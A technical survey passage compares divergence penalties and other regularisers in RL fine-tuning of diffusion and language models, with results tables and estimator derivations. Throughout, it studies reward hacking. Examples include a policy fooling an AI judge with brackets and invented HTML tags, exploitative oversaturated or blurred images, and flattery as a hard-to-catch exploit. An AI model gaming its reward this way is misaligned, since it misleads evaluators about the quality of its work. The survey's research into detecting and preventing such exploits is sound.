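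Jena and colleagues found that early steps determine what kind of picture appears and later steps fill in fine detail. A penalty concentrated on early steps would probably protect variety in pose and layout but leave more room for exploits such as oversaturated textures. Their method therefore relies more on the original model at the start of image generation and shifts towards the tuned one later.

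The same squared velocity difference is sometimes called a Wasserstein penalty. When each model generates an image from the same starting noise, the resulting pairs give one way to transport one distribution into the other, so the typical distance within a pair is at least as large as the Wasserstein distance. If the reference's velocities vary smoothly across noisy images, small velocity differences between the models keep each pair close. The penalty therefore limits both divergences. But this Wasserstein distance is based on differences between the numbers that represent the images, and those differences may have little to do with what the images depict.

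### Penalties on the finished images

Passaro and colleagues keep the velocity penalty and add another term that acts directly on the distribution of finished images. They try three versions:

- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares the typical distance between the policy's images and the reference's with the typical distances inside each set.
- **Fréchet distance** compares the averages and covariances of image features computed by other networks.
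- **A perceptual diversity term** rewards differences between the policy's own images, using DreamSim, a measure trained to match human judgements of similarity.

For an exact KL anchor, the best policy is still an exponential tilt of the reference, but with a corrected reward:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)+\lambda\,c(y;\pi^*)}{\beta}\right)$$

where λ sets the strength of the added term. Under MMD, the correction c is the average distance from y to the policy's images minus its average distance to the reference's. An image therefore gains if it is unlike the policy's other images and loses if it is unlike the reference's.

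Because the correction depends on what else the policy produces, the odds between equally rewarded images can now differ from those in the reference. Suppose two kinds of picture earn the same reward, have nothing in common, and make up 90% and 10% of the reference's images. With a KL penalty alone, the best policy keeps those shares. By our calculation, adding the perceptual term at λ = 2β changes them to about 76% and 24%.

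MMD also treats rare exploits differently from the penalties discussed earlier. If a policy replaces a share ε of the reference's output with one particular image, the MMD penalty is ε² times a number that depends on how far that image is from the reference's images, not on its probability under the reference. Using an exploit in 1% of outputs therefore incurs a ten-thousandth of the penalty for using it every time. In theory, MMD should stop one template from dominating the outputs but do little to prevent occasional artefacts.

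Passaro and colleagues tested the three terms on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with three random seeds per setting. They compared policies at the first checkpoint where each reached a given proxy reward, so that a penalty could not look better just because it slowed learning.

The table gives results at a score of 0.96 on each task. The KL-only row uses the strongest penalty that still reached the target. Drift is a distance from the untuned model's images, and diversity is the average perceptual difference between images for the same prompt.

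| Penalty | GenEval: drift | GenEval: diversity | Text: drift | Text: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL only | 120 | 0.174 | 137 | 0.192 |
| KL and MMD | 111 | 0.196 | 125 | 0.197 |
| KL and Fréchet | 112 | 0.193 | 121 | 0.213 |
| KL and perceptual diversity | 114 | 0.225 | 136 | 0.224 |

Each term mostly improved the property it targets. The perceptual term, which only pushes the policy's images apart, increased diversity the most (by 29% on GenEval) but reduced drift the least. MMD and Fréchet distance also pull images towards the reference, and they reduced drift more, though the largest reduction across the trials was about 12%. None of the policies recovered the untuned model's diversity, which was 0.302 on the GenEval prompts and 0.258 on the text prompts.

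Some of these figures may overstate the benefits of the new terms because the evaluation metrics resemble them. The drift measure is also a Fréchet distance. The diversity score uses a different branch of DreamSim from the one used in training, but both branches were trained on the same kind of judgement.

Changing only the strength of the KL penalty also had a large effect on drift and diversity at equal reward. On the text task, raising β from 2 to 5 cut drift from 219 to 137 and raised diversity from 0.128 to 0.192. At β = 6, however, the policy no longer reliably reached a reward of 0.96.

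Passaro and colleagues did not count exploits. The untuned model scored only 0.63 on GenEval, so some drift was necessary for it to follow prompts better. Two preference models gave similar scores to images from models trained under each penalty, so individual images were probably about equally good. The results are therefore evidence about repetition, but they provide little evidence about blur or noise.

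*iADD* (2026) also separates reward from diversity by comparing each at a fixed level of the other. Adding a KL penalty reduced exploitation in its trials, but the paper's own training method did better without one.

### Templates under a "Wasserstein" penalty

In *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe two methods that fail in different ways. ORW-CFM-W2, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, trains a flow model on its own images, gives higher-reward images more weight, and adds the squared velocity penalty under the name Wasserstein-2. They report that it optimized reward aggressively and ended up producing template-like images, while DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset, kept moderate diversity but stopped improving in reward.

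Their final scores for Stable Diffusion 3 are less dramatic. The training reward was the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Policy | CLIP score | Diversity | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.27 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 0.97 |
| DPO | 31.30 | 4.78 | 5.82 | 1.48 |
| ORW-CFM-W2 | 31.42 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 1.22 |
| ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 | 6.27 | 1.61 |

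DPO and ORW-CFM-W2 happened to reach almost the same reward, so this is a matched comparison. ORW-CFM-W2 had lower diversity, although the standard errors of about 0.4 leave some doubt about that difference. Its aesthetic score was clearly lower than DPO's and also below the untuned model's, which would fit exploitation. However, ImageReward, a model of human preferences, still rated its images above the untuned model's.

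The difference could easily come from the training data rather than the penalty. A model that trains on its own images can keep reinforcing a template once it starts to produce one, while DPO keeps learning from images someone else selected. These results also don't test the Wasserstein optimum from the previous section, because a squared velocity difference only bounds the Wasserstein distance.

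ADRPO, the new method from Fan and colleagues, uses the same velocity penalty as ORW-CFM-W2 but changes its strength for each image. The coefficient is β₀ − A, where A is the image's reward minus the average reward for its prompt. In the image trials β₀ was 1 and A was limited to between −1 and 1, so the penalty ranged from zero for the best images to twice its base strength for the worst. Unlike ORW-CFM-W2, ADRPO also trains the model to move away from low-scoring images, so the improvement cannot be credited to the changing penalty alone.

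### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, adjusts the penalty in almost the opposite way to ADRPO. It ranks each image in a batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models, then applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that rank much higher on the proxy than on the other two. An image that exploits the proxy is likely to score well on it, so ADRPO would penalise that image lightly, while GARDO would penalise it if it ranked much lower on the other models.

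GARDO also replaces the reference with the current policy from time to time. In theory, this mainly weakens the penalty. If the policy reached its reverse-KL optimum between resets, each round would multiply the odds by exp(R/β), so k rounds would give the same result as training once with a coefficient of β/k. GARDO's third component gives extra credit to high-scoring images that differ from the rest of their group.

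The table shows the results after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. HPSv3 is a preference model that played no part in training.

| Policy | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

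The results from He and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that penalising about 10% of images is enough to prevent reward hacking. Without the diversity component, GARDO avoided about 60% of the fall in HPSv3 at a similar GenEval score, but it still scored below the untuned model. If HPSv3 is taken as the true reward, both GARDO policies meet the definition of reward hacking they adopt from Laidlaw and colleagues. On the text task, the full version roughly matched the untuned model after 600 steps.

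The policy with KL on every image had the best HPSv3 score, but it had learned much less of the task. A penalty on every image can also block useful new behaviour. In a separate trial, He and colleagues trained models to draw up to nine objects and then asked for ten. The untuned model succeeded 1% of the time, a policy with a strong KL penalty 9%, one with no penalty 28%, and GARDO 38%.

### Forward KL and anchoring to data

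DDRL, a method from Ye and colleagues, replaces the reverse-KL penalty with a forward KL whose samples come from a dataset. In practice, it trains the model on the reward while continuing ordinary diffusion training on stored images, which can be real or generated in advance by the starting model.

Simply switching to forward KL would change the optimum, as earlier sections explained. Ye and colleagues avoid this by transforming the reward. With a coefficient of 1, the best density ratio under forward KL is 1/(Λ − R). If they replace R with −exp(−(R − Z)/β) and choose Z so that the probabilities sum to 1 at Λ = 0, the ratio becomes

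$$\frac{1}{0+\exp\!\left(-(R-Z)/\beta\right)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{R-Z}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the optimum under reverse KL. But they leave out this transformation when they train. Their experiments are therefore closer to a test of an ordinary forward-KL penalty than to a test of their theorem.

The text task used images generated by the starting model, so the anchor was nearly the same as in reverse-KL training. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the method, minus the percentage in which they preferred DDRL.

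| Method | Text accuracy | ImageReward | Human preference against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.566 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO (no KL penalty) | 0.846 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO (reverse KL) | 0.845 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| DDRL (forward KL) | 0.823 | 1.14 | 0 |

The rewards are close enough for a useful comparison. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO both tended to simplify the scene around a large central caption, though people disliked Flow-GRPO's images less. DDRL kept more of the original style and realism. This suggests that the penalties changed how much the policies used the same exploit.

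In video, the visible exploits differed between training methods. Ye and colleagues trained Cosmos2.5, a model meant to generate physically plausible video, on the average of scores for visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. DanceGRPO produced over-coloured, over-stylised clips and earned the highest average, while its score for agreement with the prompt fell. Flow-GRPO produced blurred, jittery clips. For one prompt about a boiling kettle, DanceGRPO's clip scored 1.80 and DDRL's 1.83, although DanceGRPO's was almost static and heavily stylised and DDRL's looked realistic.

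That example shows that very different results can get similar scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Flow-GRPO used 10 sampling steps in training, while the other two used 20. Flow-GRPO also used guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt, while DDRL did not. Either difference might have contributed to the blur.

People still favoured DDRL. After 256 training iterations, its videos beat the untuned model's in 32% of comparisons and lost in 16%. The other three policies, one with no KL penalty and two with reverse KL, won 4–8% of their comparisons and lost 32–84%.

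A forward-KL penalty is weak against rare exploits, but the exploits here were common in the trained policies' outputs. A network also uses the same weights for every image, so learning to add noise or garish colours probably makes it worse at reconstructing the stored images. Ye and colleagues found that when the diffusion loss on stored images rose by more than 10%, the policy's outputs were mostly exploits.

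They also trained with a reverse-KL coefficient of 0.1, ten times the value they chose for the main trials. The measured KL stopped growing midway through training, but noisy textures appeared later. They explain that the penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the policy's partly finished images, and the reference's predictions become unreliable when those images are unfamiliar. A simpler explanation is that the policy may still be exchanging one kind of departure for another, since a constant KL shows only that the total departure has stopped growing.

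*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses forward KL to fit the policy to a reward-based target rather than to keep it near a reference. For each prompt, it samples a group of paths and trains the policy to give them probabilities proportional to the exponential of their rewards. In a small simulation, ordinary training collapsed onto one group of high-scoring outputs despite a KL penalty, while TMPO covered every such group. On the image generator FLUX.1-dev, *TMPO* reports 9.1% more diversity than earlier methods. But if the reward overrates an exploit, the target includes that exploit, so covering the target well would preserve it.

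### When a stronger penalty makes images worse

*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these approaches on another generator, Z-Image. The table shows results for two of the paper's four rewards. Quality is an automatic rating that was not used in training.

| Method | GenEval reward | Quality | HPSv2.1 reward | Quality |
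|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, coefficient 0.0001 | 0.938 | 3.24 | 0.377 | 4.05 |
| KL, coefficient 0.01 | 0.952 | 3.17 | 0.350 | 3.38 |
| DDRL | 0.923 | 3.64 | 0.330 | 3.41 |
| GARDO | 0.758 | 3.36 | 0.271 | 2.91 |
| CCR | 0.960 | 4.33 | 0.367 | 4.46 |

DDRL improved quality with one reward but reduced it with the other, and GARDO lost much of the reward. Neither method repeated the success its developers reported. However, Zheng and colleagues used a different generator and training algorithm than the developers did, and their stored images for DDRL came from another model.

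Making the KL penalty 100 times stronger lowered this quality rating with all four rewards, probably because it pulled the policy towards the reference model, which produces poor images without guidance. Image generators usually use classifier-free guidance, which predicts the velocity with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Zheng and colleagues trained without it. Z-Image's quality rating was 3.02 without guidance and 3.92 with strong guidance.

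In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by anchoring the policy to the guided version of the original model. Like DPO, their method uses the rewards implied by the policy's density ratios, which are known only up to a constant. Subtracting a group average removes the constant, so they can train the policy to match differences in reward. They also adjust the penalty's strength according to the reward, so that it slows early learning less but still restrains exploitation later. They report less reward hacking, judged by preference scores not used in training.

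Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the tuned model's departure from the original matters when its size stays the same. At each sampling step, they took the difference between the tuned and original velocities and rotated it towards or away from the direction of guidance. Rotating it towards guidance made images clearer and closer to the prompt but lowered the reward. Rotating it away from guidance quickly degraded the images and often made generation fail.

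At a given noisy image, all these rotations have the same squared velocity difference, so the usual penalty would be the same for each. It limits how far the policy moves at each step but doesn't distinguish departures that improve the picture from those that ruin it.

The paper's own method, CCR, adds a training term that nudges the policy in the direction of guidance. It gave the highest quality ratings in the table with little or no loss of reward. But with three of the four rewards, its images scored higher for sharpness than those of the original model with strong guidance. The sharpness measure responds to any rapid change in brightness, including noise, so some of the apparent gain may be over-sharpening.

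## How much of the difference comes from the implementation?

Two implementations of a KL penalty can train a policy differently. A language model has too many possible answers for a program to compute the divergence exactly, so the program estimates it from the answers the policy writes. The choice of estimate, and where the program uses it, can result in a different penalty from the one intended. Some differences between trials may therefore come from the code rather than the choice of divergence.

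### Two estimates and two places to put them

Write t for the density ratio of one sampled token. The two most common estimates of the reverse KL are

$$K_1=\log t,\qquad K_3=\log t+\frac{1}{t}-1$$

K1 and K3 both equal the reverse KL when averaged over the policy's own tokens, because 1/t, the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, averages to 1. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample and is never negative. For a token that the policy has made half as likely, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31.

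A program can include either estimate in the reward by treating it as a plain number and subtracting β times it from the score, as Ziegler and colleagues did with K1. It can instead put the estimate in the loss and differentiate it with respect to the policy's weights, as GRPO does with K3.

The true gradient needs both operations. A change in the weights alters the estimate for a given token, and it also alters how often the policy samples that token:

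$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[K]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla K]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[K\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) work out the consequences. The table shows which divergence each combination reduces at a single token.

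| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reverse KL | None (the gradient is noise around zero) |
| K3 | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Forward KL |

Earlier sections relied on the result for K3 in the loss, which takes three lines to derive. At a given prefix, meaning the prompt and the text written so far, with a the next token:

$$\begin{aligned}\nabla K_3&=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{t}\right)\nabla\log\pi(a)\\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\nabla K_3]&=\sum_a\pi(a)\nabla\log\pi(a)-\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\nabla\log\pi(a)\\ &=0+\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\end{aligned}$$

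In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with K3 in the loss approaches the forward-KL optimum β/(Λ − R), not the exponential tilt. They regard this as a bug. The term 1/t − 1 is meant only to reduce noise, and multiplying it by any constant leaves the average of the estimate unchanged. But that constant also scales the strength of the penalty, so setting it to zero removes the penalty entirely.

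The prefixes still come from the policy, whereas a forward KL between whole answers would take them from the reference. The penalty therefore gives a GRPO policy no training signal on answers whose opening words it no longer writes. Training on such answers seemed to protect old skills in the CoKL experiments.

This matters for exploits because the two stable combinations penalize rare tokens very differently. If the policy makes a token 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference, K1 in the reward pushes it down with a weight of 6.9, while K3 in the loss does so with a weight just under its maximum of 1. K3 in the loss is GRPO's usual penalty, so GRPO may protect only weakly against rare, high-scoring outputs, as theory predicts for forward KL.

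The difference is small while the policy stays close to the reference, as the theory predicts. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics at β = 0.001 and got similar rewards at each level of KL from both versions. They then trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model, so the policy started much further from its reference, and the reverse KL barely fell with K3 in the loss.

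Putting K3 in the reward is sometimes worse than using no penalty. When the policy samples a token that it has made rare, 1/t is large, so the token receives a large penalty and the policy makes it rarer still. The effective penalty is the reverse KL minus the forward KL. Suppose the reference chooses between two words with equal probability. If the policy moves to 60–40, the two KLs almost cancel and the penalty is close to zero. At 99–1, the reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61, so the policy gains 0.98β for almost never choosing one of the words.

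### Training with all four combinations

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics questions, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The reward was an exact check of the final answer. They tested the models on two sets of mathematics questions and on college physics, chemistry and biology.

K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β on both models. K1 in the loss made training unstable at some values of β and otherwise gave results similar to those with no penalty. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss.

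Of these last two, K1 in the reward gave better models. On Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were on average 6.2% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19.1% higher on the science subjects. On Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.9%) than on science (3.7%).

Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correct gradient, and another trial supports this explanation. Using an estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the missing term, so K3 used this way gives the true reverse-KL gradient. On Qwen at β = 0.1, K3 in the loss alone did worse than K1 in the reward, K1 in both places and K3 in both places.

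However, the trial does not isolate the direction of the KL, because K1 in the reward also penalizes each token for the divergence of the tokens that follow it, and K3 in the loss does not. The strength of the penalty may differ too. Raising β lowered the scores under both stable combinations, and in a separate test of predicting program outputs, the model trained with no penalty did best. If K1 in the reward restrains the policy less at the same β, that alone could explain some of its lead. The policies trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference in forward KL, but that is weak evidence about overall strength because K3 in the loss directly reduces forward KL at each token.

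A penalty was more useful when the training samples were out of date. Large training runs often save time by generating answers with an older copy of the policy, and none of the four combinations has the right gradient in that case. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on an arithmetic puzzle at β = 0.005. Training stayed stable only with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and runs without a penalty became unstable.

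An exact check leaves little to exploit, so these results concern stability and accuracy. Depending on the implementation, four runs with the same named divergence and the same β can end in anything from the best model to a collapsed one.

### A penalty on tokens and a penalty on answers

For KL, a program can compute the penalty on a whole answer by adding up the penalties on its tokens. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows in its proof of this chain rule that the prefixes must come from the distribution that the divergence averages over, which is the policy for reverse KL and the reference for forward KL.

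Other divergences have no such rule. If a token's distribution does not depend on earlier tokens, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the chi-squared divergences of the separate tokens, the divergence of the whole answer is

$$\chi^2=(1+c_1)(1+c_2)\cdots(1+c_T)-1$$

The table gives our calculations for the case where every token has a divergence of 0.01.

| | KL | Chi-squared | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
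| 200 tokens, added up | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 tokens, whole answer | 2 | 6.3 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 tokens, added up | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 tokens, whole answer | 10 | 21,000 | 1.99 |

A "chi-squared penalty" can therefore be computed on whole answers or summed over tokens, and the two versions treat rare exploits differently. In the earlier example, the reference gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of one third. Suppose the policy samples the first four tokens from the reference's distribution and, if they match the start of that answer, writes the other 196 with certainty. It then gives this answer 1.2% of the time. The chi-squared penalty on whole answers is more than 10⁹¹. The token penalties add up to only 4.8, because each of the 196 tokens contributes 2 and the policy reaches them in 1.2% of its answers. The reverse KL is 2.7 whether it is computed on whole answers or summed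 over tokens.

A token-level chi-squared penalty heavily discourages a single bizarre token, but it does little against an exploit made of individually plausible tokens that the reference policy would almost never combine. The guarantee for χPO concerns a penalty on whole answers, while the seven-penalty trial on Gemma applied its penalties to tokens, so the two involve different chi-squared penalties.

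Even for KL, where the token-level and whole-answer versions agree in value, their gradients differ, and researchers disagree about which to use. *EMA Policy Gradient* recommends the token-level gradient for reasoning models because their answers are long and their rewards reliable. Yao and colleagues use the whole-answer gradient, as does the combination that performed best on mathematics in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

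### References that move

Some methods replace the reference during training, which changes what a given divergence restrains. *EMA Policy Gradient* anchors the policy to a moving average of its own past weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

where θ stands for the policy's weights and η is slightly below 1. A penalty towards a fixed reference eventually balances the pull of the reward, and the policy stops. With a moving average, the reference follows. By our calculation from the paper's equations, under a steady pull the policy keeps moving at a fraction

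$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta F}$$

of its unpenalised speed, where α is the learning rate and F measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. The penalty limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far. That can help with a reliable reward. Combined with a more precise KL estimate, the moving reference raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad mathematics from 50.8% to 53.9%. With a flawed reward, it would only postpone exploitation.

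Periodic resets should have a similar effect, because k rounds of training with coefficient β, each anchored to the result of the last, have the same optimum as one round with β/k (see the section on image generators). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarised Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the true reward. They compared β = 0.3 with resets every 200 steps against β = 0.06 without resets. The proxy rewards roughly matched at the point the theory predicted, but the true reward was much higher with resets.

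The best policies with resets beat reference summaries in 78.1% of comparisons, compared with 62.2% for the best policies without resets. Resets also clearly helped on two of the three other models but made no difference on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Without resets, no fixed β reached the same true reward at the same KL from the starting model. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the true reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted. The path training takes can therefore matter as well as the optimum, so two penalties could give different results just because they slow training at different times.

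He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, combine a fixed reference with a moving one. Many training algorithms already keep each update close to the current policy π_t, in addition to penalising distance from the original π₀. Their method replaces both restraints with a weighted sum of two reverse KLs, which equals a single reverse KL to a blend of the two policies, up to a constant:

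$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)=\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{C}\,\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\right)+\text{constant}$$

α is the weight on the original policy. If every round reached its optimum, each round would multiply the log density ratio relative to π₀ by 1 − α and then add R/β. The ratio would settle at R/(αβ), which is the ordinary reverse-KL optimum with coefficient αβ. At α = 0.1, the coefficient of the lasting penalty is therefore a tenth of β. At α = 0, nothing keeps the policy near its starting point, and He, Qu and colleagues saw needlessly long answers, with 8% missing the marker that ends a response.

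The method with the blended reference won 92.4% of comparisons with the starting model on average over three tasks, against 85.2% for GRPO. The paper also reports that it earned more reward for a given amount of KL. But the paper measures this method's KL against the blended reference, which follows the policy, and the other methods' KL against the starting model. A policy can move far from the starting model and still have a low KL against a reference that moves with it, so the second comparison is weak evidence about efficiency.

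### Replacing the anchor with a preference for flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues also tried removing the reference altogether. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r]-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla J\big\|^2$$

where ∇J is the gradient of the average proxy reward with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength. The second term favours flat optima, where small changes to the weights hardly alter the reward. If two similar answers get very different proxy scores while their true quality is similar, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy is likely to depend on such errors. The proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, so for language models it is only a motivation.

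The program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the update.

The clearest tests used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In one version, a rule checked the answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer graded the response from 1 to 5. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved by two sizes of Qwen2.5.

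| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | AI judge, 0.5B | AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, the AI judge's scores rose sharply while the policy's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to fool the judge with many brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5B policy eventually solved almost nothing. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, and gradient regularisation worked better.

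With the rule-based reward, the 0.5B policy trained without regularisation concentrated on formatting, which is unsurprising because formatting was worth up to 3 points and a correct answer only 2. Gradient regularisation gave slightly worse formatting and more correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues call the focus on formatting a kind of reward hacking, although the policy did produce the format that the reward was meant to encourage. They also apply the term to a shift towards easy questions on MATH, a harder test. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularisation and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. Those changes are small and seem to come from single runs.

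When the reward was a learned model of general helpfulness, the win-rate gains over a KL penalty were 1.6 points for both the 0.5B and 1.5B models and 6.4 points for the 3B model.

The mathematics results are less informative about KL penalties than they look. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these runs, and their value of 0.05 was probably too strong for the rule-based reward, since the smaller model did better with no penalty. They also gave gradient regularisation a higher learning rate. Their code put the KL term in the loss using the standard estimate in TRL. Tang and Munos list TRL among the libraries affected by the gradient problem, so the baseline was probably a token-level forward KL.

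They name the exploits but do not count them, so the table cannot show whether the KL policies used fewer brackets or found other tricks. Still, the results suggest that exploits differ in how easily a small change to the policy destroys the gain, which no divergence measures. A trick that needs exact punctuation is fragile in this sense. Flattery probably isn't, because many wordings of it score well. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong.

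### What a comparison must hold fixed

An experiment tests a divergence only if the code follows that divergence's gradient. Researchers can check this on a problem small enough to solve exactly, as Shah and colleagues did with short binary sequences. When researchers compare two penalties, they should apply both to the same unit, either tokens or whole answers, and measure both against the same fixed reference policy. They should also match the learning rate, the limits on each update and the age of the samples.

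The coefficient β is the exception, because the same value exerts different pressure under different penalties. Researchers need to try several values for each penalty and compare policies that reach the same proxy reward, as Passaro and colleagues did for images. They should also try the same number of values for each, because the best score tends to rise with the number of runs even when every setting is equally good. If win rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of two runs will beat the true win rate by an average of about 1.1 points, and the best of eight by about 2.8. The judge that selects β should not also supply the final scores, because its score for the selected run is likely to be inflated by the same chance variation.

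It also helps to train the same divergence with two correct implementations, such as K1 in the reward and K3 in both the reward and the loss. Their average gradients are identical, so any gap between the resulting policies comes from noise or the code. A gap between two divergences means little unless it is clearly larger than that. When Shah and colleagues ran both implementations, K1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and K3 in the reward and the loss did best on the science subjects.
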